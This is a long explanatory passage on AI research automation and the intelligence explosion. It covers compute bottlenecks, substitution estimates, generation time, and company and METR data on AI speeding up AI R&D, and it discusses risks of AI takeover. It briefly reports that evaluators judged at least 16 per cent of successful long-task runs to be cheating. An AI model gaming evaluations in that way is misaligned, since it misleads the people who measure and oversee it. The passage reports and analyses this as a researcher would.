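To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went on experiments, and only 10 per cent on the final training runs of models it released. The standard model of the feedback loop does not include this constraint, so in it twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, whatever equipment they have.

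Suppose OpenAI had used AI to do the work of 20 million researchers in 2025. Epoch AI's figures for that year imply that about 620,000 of its chips were doing training and experiments, so each AI researcher could have used one chip for 45 minutes a day. A company with the same chips and 2,000 human researchers (an invented number) would have 310 chips for each person around the clock. OpenAI could have run fewer AI researchers and used their chips for experiments, but even switching all 480,000 of those chips, which would have left no AI researchers, would have less than doubled the computing power for experiments.

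A very large workforce could therefore spend most of its time waiting, either for chips to become free or for experiments to finish.

### The ceiling in the economists' formula

Economists often model scarce equipment with the CES production function (the letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

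pace of progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour, both measured so that today's amount is 1. The weight α is the importance of computing power. For a company that spends sensibly, α is about equal to computing power's share of the research budget. ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements.

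Suppose that both inputs have equal weight, ρ is −0.2 and the company gets no more chips. Then K stays at 1 and the formula becomes

pace of progress = [0.5 + 0.5 ÷ L^0.2]^(−5)

As L grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, leaving only the 0.5, and 0.5^(−5) = 32. Progress can therefore never be more than 32 times as fast as it is now, however many researchers the company adds. For other values of ρ the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), which rises very quickly as ρ nears zero.

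| ρ | σ | Pace with 2,000 times the labour | Pace with 2 million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 12 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 22 | 125 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 45 | 1,414 | None |

Amdahl's law also has a ceiling, but there the cause is serial steps, while here it is a shortage of chips.

Economists' estimates of ρ in the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used a figure from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4, and argued that at this value an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

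The ceiling also depends on α, which Forethought treats as less important than ρ. But if computing power has two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 is about 8 (1.5^5) instead of 32. And a company could not stay at its top speed for long, because each improvement would take more experiments on the same chips than the last (the fishing-out effect).

### Opposite answers from the same data

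Factories are a poor guide to AI laboratories, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, chip prices and training at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, the price of a calculation fell steeply compared with wages. How much companies increased their computing power per employee in response shows how easily computing power and staff can replace each other.

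Whitfill and Wu first assumed that research depends on how many calculations researchers can run, and estimated a σ of 2.58. This means that when computing became 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6 per cent more of it per employee. On that estimate, chips and researchers are good substitutes and there is no ceiling.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The number of such experiments a company can run is its computing power for research divided by the computing power a full-size run needs. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

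Both estimates start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. The price of a calculation fell, and if that is the relevant price, the shift suggests that computing and researchers are substitutes. But training runs grew faster than the price of a calculation fell, so each full-size experiment became more expensive. If the price of an experiment is used instead, the shift suggests that they are complements.

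If chips and researchers are substitutes, an explosion needs only the usual condition that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If they are complements, Whitfill and Wu's model produces an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, though the second estimate depends on that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments use nine times as much computing power as final training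 runs. That figure may be higher partly because it counts more kinds of training as experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, σ would be unaffected, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

The estimate of 2.58 has other problems. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, it fell to 0.89, just below 1, which indicates complements. Taking the size of training runs into account also changed the result completely, which should not have happened if researchers needed only calculations. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

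### What happens to r

Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates of r were mostly above 1, also worked out what happens to them if computing power counts as an input. They took the case where σ is exactly 1, which has no ceiling, and guessed that companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing. The formula then becomes

research effort = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26 per cent, and r falls to a third of its former value. This lowers the central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between about 0.4 and 0.6. Even the upper ends of the 90 per cent intervals fall below 1 for computer vision and reinforcement learning, while the upper end for language models is 1.07.

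So computing power can stop an explosion without being a hard bottleneck, as long as it is an important input that doesn't grow. If its weight were one-half instead of two-thirds, r would fall by half, which is the reduction Eth and Davidson made.

### Doing more with the same chips

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought paper on computing power, expects a higher ceiling than the figures from other industries imply, because he thinks a huge, highly capable AI workforce could find many ways to learn more from the same chips.

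It could run smaller experiments, for example, and use them to predict what would work at full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and further research might improve the predictions. Davidson adds that the world can now run far fewer experiments near full size than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

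That is good evidence against a σ close to zero. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, since much of the value of methods such as the transformer comes from a growing supply of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, smaller experiments also bring only a one-off gain. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a company can run 1,000 times as many. But for progress to keep accelerating, experiments have to keep shrinking relative to the largest models, so the AI researchers have to keep getting better at extrapolating from them.

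Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of researchers. The argument for a ceiling assumed that one input was fixed, so it no longer holds.

The reply is that researchers need to learn about the next model, which will be more capable than the last. A test at a tenth of full size uses a tenth of the computing power of a full-size run, however good the algorithms are. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments have to grow with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. A company might get around this for a while by using less and less computing power to train models only as capable as its current best. It could then run more experiments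 and more copies of the model, but its AI researchers wouldn't get smarter until it used the computing power it had saved to train a better model.

Smarter researchers might also waste fewer experiments. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast. Estimates of ρ from factories leave out this effect because they measure the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and choosing well from the ideas at hand can reduce the number of experiments only so far. In Karpathy's run, 20 of 700 experiments found an improvement. A researcher who never tested a bad idea would have needed 20 experiments, 35 times fewer, and would have needed better ideas to improve on that.

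Some of Davidson's doubts are about the formula. Economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because firms gradually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. But extrapolating a ρ of zero to such large changes in the ratio is just as risky, and a reorganised laboratory would still have to try out its new methods on the same chips.

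In the extreme case, researchers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads and need no separate equipment. Davidson offers this only as a toy example. AI researchers run on chips, so their mental arithmetic would still use computing power, and far less efficiently than an ordinary program would.

He also estimates ρ by working backwards from the maximum speed-up that extra researchers could bring. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, so he rules out a ρ below about −0.3, and he thinks the most likely range is −0.2 to 0. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, but it is still a judgment about the point in dispute, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe the maximum is low.

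With 2,000 times the labour, progress would be 12 times as fast at one end of this range and 45 times as fast at the other, so Forethought slightly understates the difference when it says the exact value matters little in the early stages. Even at the low end, though, a year's progress would take only a month. Overall, Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone could, in less than a year, do the work of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power. At the recent growth rate of about threefold a year, computing power would take more than ten years to increase that much.

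Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers computing budgets of different sizes to see how much less those with small budgets discover. The experiment would be easier if the researchers were AI models, since a company could give copies of the same model different numbers of chips and be sure they were otherwise alike.

### How long training takes

More chips would shorten the queue for experiments, but each training run would still take time. Using data on 38 models, Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

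The reason comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a company wants a model ready by a certain date. If it starts early, it gets more months of computing. If it starts late, it can use better chips and algorithms. In a simple version of this tradeoff, the best length for a run is

length in years = 1 ÷ (growth rate of algorithms + growth rate of hardware)

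where both are continuous growth rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly improvements. Epoch AI's figures are a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold improvement in the performance of hardware for its price. The growth rates are then 1.10 and 0.30, which makes the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With the slower progress that Sevilla and colleagues assumed in 2022, the limit was 14 to 15 months.

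Long training runs are therefore partly a result of slow progress. If AI researchers improved algorithms ten times as fast, the same formula would give a best length of about one month, since a longer run would be out of date before it finished. Anyone who treats three-month training runs as a fixed obstacle to an explosion probably overestimates how much they would slow it down. The formula is less useful for estimating the shortest possible run, because a model trained for one month gets a third of the computing power it would get in three, and better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

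### Ord's argument about generation time

Real improvements come in steps, but the equations behind most models of an intelligence explosion treat feedback as continuous, as if every improvement immediately made the researchers better. Ord defines the "generation time" as the time taken by one full cycle, in which an AI system helps to build its successor, and shows that it determines whether progress can head towards infinity.

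Suppose an AI system starts with an ability of 1, and each generation adds the square of its current ability. Over the first five generations, its ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but ability is still finite at any given date, because only a limited number of generations have passed and each added a limited amount. If ability grew continuously under the same rule, it would become infinite in the time of one generation, when the stepwise system has only reached 2.

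The result holds whenever the generation time is fixed or cannot shrink below some minimum. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, confirm it in a different model, using the same values of λ and β as Chan and colleagues. If improvements take effect immediately, software quality becomes infinite after about 17 months. With any fixed delay, it stays finite, although the number of digits needed to write it eventually grows by about 39 per cent during each delay period.

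Progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord gives a toy example that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed in 1985. AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the research. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

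But suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. The first five doublings take almost four years in total, and after that computers double in speed every month. This is ordinary exponential growth, though it would make computers about 4,000 times faster every year.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely and expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, human research produces steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit, perhaps set by the available chips, the training data or the kind of algorithm.

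Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI ability will become infinite, so his result rules out something that few people expected. He points out that AI could still be dangerous, since research that went just ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. The result is more useful for judging forecasts of a very rapid explosion. If a generation takes three months, a 100,000-fold improvement in a year would require each of the year's four generations to be about 18 times better than the last. With a new generation every week, each would have to improve by only 25 per cent.

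His analysis also affects how to interpret the data. Progress can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. This would be the case if growth was 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued. Some measures can also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI system never failed at the kinds of task in the test, even if it were still bad at other things.

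### Improving a model without retraining it

A company can improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. It can give the model additional training, such as reinforcement learning on new tasks, or better tools and instructions. Some of these changes take far less time than a full training run, so the loop could repeat many times while the next large model is still in training.

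Chan and colleagues list this as a possible way around long training runs, but say nobody knows how far it could go. Ord compares feedback loops of different lengths. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, while improving the methods used in the main stage of training takes months. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold (the program that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soonest, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold might improve somewhat, but its underlying model stays the same.

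Additional training changes the model itself, so it could probably improve performance more than a new scaffold could. But a method that requires a different design, as the transformer did, still couldn't be used until a new model was trained. An intelligence explosion might therefore alternate between quick gains on an existing model and longer waits for the next one. Ord suggests that leading AI companies should have to report their generation times, particularly for the main stage of training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

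## Is AI progress speeding up? Company data and dated forecasts

The formulas do not show whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Three leading companies have published figures on this, and the figures support different conclusions.

### What the companies report

| Company | Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
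| Anthropic | Approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (spring 2026) |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that people did not have to steer or add to | Not given | About 12% (October 2026) |

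The hours in OpenAI's figure are the time a task would take a person. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) says researchers had delegated these tasks, so they are real work and not a benchmark. Results depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

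The success rate on delegated work understates agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents get better, and overstates it if researchers learn which tasks agents fail and keep those for themselves. People also still help with many longer tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

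Anthropic's rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is the most dramatic change in the table, but its size depends on where the company draws the line between high-level and closer supervision. If many tasks were just short of that line in March, a modest improvement could have moved them across it together.

Google DeepMind provides the main evidence against a speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

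However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true, although they are hard to reconcile. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at its old pace.

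### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Suppose an engineer spends half the day writing code and the other half deciding what to build, talking to colleagues and checking results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

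Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out, however, that faster coding can raise code output only so far if the other work is a strict bottleneck. This engineer's output could at most double, even if coding took no time. So an eightfold rise suggests either that AI is also doing some of the other work or that the extra code needs less thought per line. Doing the other work faster would speed up research, but producing more code of less importance might not.

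Anthropic gives an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That doesn't mean Anthropic gained four years of research, since it would probably never have given anyone four years to make these fixes.

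Researchers also need chips to test the extra code. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but the company's computing power had grown a lot too. OpenAI uses 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that nobody has shown this produces 3.1 times as much science. People also have to review what agents write. Anthropic expects a bottleneck if reviewers can't keep up, and it already has an automated reviewer read every proposed change.

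AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only Anthropic reports a large acceleration. The share of code written by AI is therefore a weak measure of acceleration.

Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The improvement is large, but a computer can score every attempt at this task, and few research problems are so easy to score.

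Success on a small problem may also fail to carry over to a large one. In another Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

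### From slower to faster programmers

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to distrust such self-reports.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

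The trial tested tools that are now far out of date, so we can infer little from it about whether AI slows programmers down today. It is still the best evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR (2026) reported newer data in February. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 per cent less, but the margins of error for both groups included no effect. The experiment had become difficult to run because many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for that reason. If AI would have helped most on those tasks, the trial underestimated the gain.

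Later evidence comes mostly from surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. That is well below Anthropic's fourfold figure, perhaps because Anthropic's staff have better models and more practice, or because the questions differed. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

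Programmers who were slower with AI in early 2025 seem to have become faster with it by 2026, so the direction of change is fairly clear. The size of the gain is still uncertain, and a laboratory's speed depends on more than how fast its programmers work.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is the strongest evidence so far that AI progress has sped up at a leading company. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

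Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

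METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so something else must have caused the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. But it also found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. If both judgments are right, most of the gain so far has come from AI making human researchers faster rather than replacing them.

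Part of the rise could also have been a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. The points fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one. METR argues in its assessment against a jump alone, but if a jump explains even part of the rise, that would matter for forecasts, because Anthropic can't count on another every year.

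Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI has dramatically accelerated progress if capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In its public August report, Anthropic said the acceleration was significant but had not reached a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that it had plausibly passed that point, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

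The plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific significance, though it shows how much an outsider's impression can depend on how a company rounds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

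Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

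The condition in that forecast is strong, because the faster progress would have to double the pace again, not just hold it at the new level. One year of scores from a handful of models can't show whether that will happen. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still below the 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, though they didn't have METR's data.

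### Outside measures

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with 50% reliability, has a longer record. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months for six years, or grown 3.3-fold a year. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) found a similar doubling time over the whole record, about 196 days, but faster growth since 2023. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, by October 2026 METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days (interval 104 to 158), or about sevenfold growth a year.

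This is evidence that progress sped up once, around 2023 or 2024, and then followed a steady exponential trend. At the start of 2026, the estimate for the period since 2023 was already about 131 days, so the year's new models barely changed it.

But METR would now have trouble detecting a newer acceleration. It put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. If the trend has continued from Claude Opus 4.6, which managed about 12 hours in February, the best models should have reached about 60 hours by December. To check that, METR would need many more tasks of a week or longer. Cheating is also a problem, since METR judged illegitimate at least 16 per cent of the successful runs it reviewed on tasks longer than eight hours.

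The benchmark time horizon also doesn't translate directly into useful research. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on slightly less than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their time horizon on the company's own work was probably around three hours or less. People may have estimated task lengths differently for the benchmark and for OpenAI's work, but benchmark tasks are also easier to hand over because somebody has already written clear instructions and a way to score the answer.

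The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best scores began to rise nearly twice as fast in 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of 8, around the time developers introduced reasoning models and used more reinforcement learning. AI systems contributed little to research then, so the pace of AI progress can nearly double without much help from AI.

This is a good reason to be cautious about the newer speed-up at Anthropic. METR's graph shows Anthropic's index recently rising by about 29 points a year, again roughly double the previous rate. AI may be the cause this time, as METR believes, but the index would look much the same if Anthropic had found another very productive training method.

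Frequent releases can also make progress look as if it is speeding up when it isn't. If a company starts releasing a model every month instead of twice a year, outsiders see each improvement sooner, even if its research is no faster. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI therefore fitted eight growth curves to the data and tried four ways of choosing which models to count, one of which fills in the gaps between releases.

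Combined revenue can also mislead because each company's share of it changes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's own growth did. Anthropic's growth has since slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter, or about 4.7-fold a year, according to a November report in Fortune.

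### Choosing the next experiment

Many people who accept that AI can write code and run experiments think humans will remain better than AI at deciding which experiments are worth running. Researchers call this skill "taste", and it matters more when chips are scarce.

Anthropic tested its models' research judgment on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's answer 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The improvement from one model to the next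 is more meaningful, because all the models faced the same choices.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a fairer comparison with people. Human experts and AI models designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

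TasteVal's doubling time is constant, so it shows rapid, steady exponential progress but no acceleration. It still weakens the argument that computing power will hold back automated research, because a company that gets the same results from less than half as many experiments has in effect more than doubled its chips for that work. However, TasteVal has only eight tasks, and someone else had already chosen the problems. Choosing a research direction for a whole company is a different skill, and OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

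### Forecasts with dates

| Forecast | Made | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code in three to six months and nearly all within a year (Amodei) | March 2025 | Too early: just over 80% at Anthropic after 14 months |
| A superhuman coder in March 2027 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Not yet due |
| All remote work automated in about 20 years (Erdil) | April 2025 | Not yet due |
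| An AI "research intern" by September 2026 (OpenAI) | October 2025 | OpenAI says it met the goal |
| An automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Not yet due |
| AI does what software engineers do within a year (Amodei) | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its successor unaided (Clark) | May 2026 | Not yet due |

OpenAI defines its research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is reasonable by that definition, but the definition includes no minimum success rate. That matters because few employers would keep a human intern who failed more than half of all half-day assignments. The 2028 goal is much harder, because an automated researcher would presumably have to do more than well-defined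 tasks.

When OpenAI published its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI takes over its research. Its authors did not all consider 2027 the most likely year. At the end of 2025 they published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than their previous model had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before then. In spring 2026 they moved their forecasts partway back toward the earlier dates.

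Whether events are following the story depends on how one reads METR's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a twofold speed-up would be several months ahead of the story. The story's figures are for something slightly different, AI's effect on algorithmic progress, which excludes gains from more computing power. AI makes that progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, about twice as fast by the end of the year and three times as fast in January 2027.

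A rough conversion is possible if we assume that algorithms and computing power each contributed half of past progress, and that only algorithms have sped up. For total progress to double, algorithmic progress has to triple. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that gain, it has made algorithmic progress about 2.6 times as fast, slightly ahead of the story. But if total progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the lower end of METR's range, AI has made algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, a point the story reached in early 2026. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic is ahead or behind.

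Other forecasters expected less. In a METR study from August 2025 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. If the pace of progress at a leading company had already doubled 14 months later, both figures now look low.

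Paul Christiano, who defended the slow side of the takeoff debate, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he now sees a high risk of AI taking over within three years, according to Forbes Australia. A takeover that soon would require very capable systems by 2029. It would also leave little time for the four-year doubling of world output that he once expected before the fastest growth.

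Ege Erdil argues the opposite in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), forecasting that AI won't be able to do all remote work until the 2040s. He thinks AI still lacks many abilities that remote workers need, that each will take large increases in computing power and data, and that software improvements can't replace those inputs for long. The rapid growth of time horizons and the results on TasteVal count against the idea that long tasks and research judgment are decades away. They are much weaker evidence against his forecast for all remote work, since the last few abilities could take far longer than the rest. His forecast is also hard to test in 2026 because its date is so far off.

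An outside estimate that one leading company has doubled its pace, mostly thanks to AI, supports the case for rapid gains, as does a research goal that OpenAI says it met on time. Evidence for slower gains includes Google DeepMind's steady index, a time-horizon trend that has not clearly steepened since 2024, and agents that still fail about half of the short research tasks they receive. The evidence favours a real acceleration at Anthropic but is weaker for the industry as a whole, and nobody has yet shown that the acceleration is self-reinforcing.

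### What the companies have not released

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would most help settle the question. Companies could publish how quickly their algorithms have become more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders also lack good figures for the computing power that companies have used to train models since 2024, so they can't tell how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from bigger training runs.

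Some of this would be easy to collect. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would give some indication of whether researchers or computing power is the bottleneck. In a note on the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill of METR write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

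Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Partway through the assessment, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. The material METR saw but could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so at least some of the missing data already exists.

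## Uneven abilities and unreliable performance

Even if AI research keeps speeding up, the systems it produces may not get better at everything. AI ability is uneven, or "jagged". A system can be far better than people at some tasks and worse than them at others they find no harder. Systems also sometimes fail at tasks they usually do well. Both problems limit how much work people can hand to AI without supervising it.

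### Why mathematics and coding came first

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a huge number of scores, so it works best where scoring takes little effort. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists fields where a program can do the scoring: mathematics (with a proof checker such as Lean), coding (by running tests), formal logic, factual questions (by looking up the answer) and games (by seeing who won).

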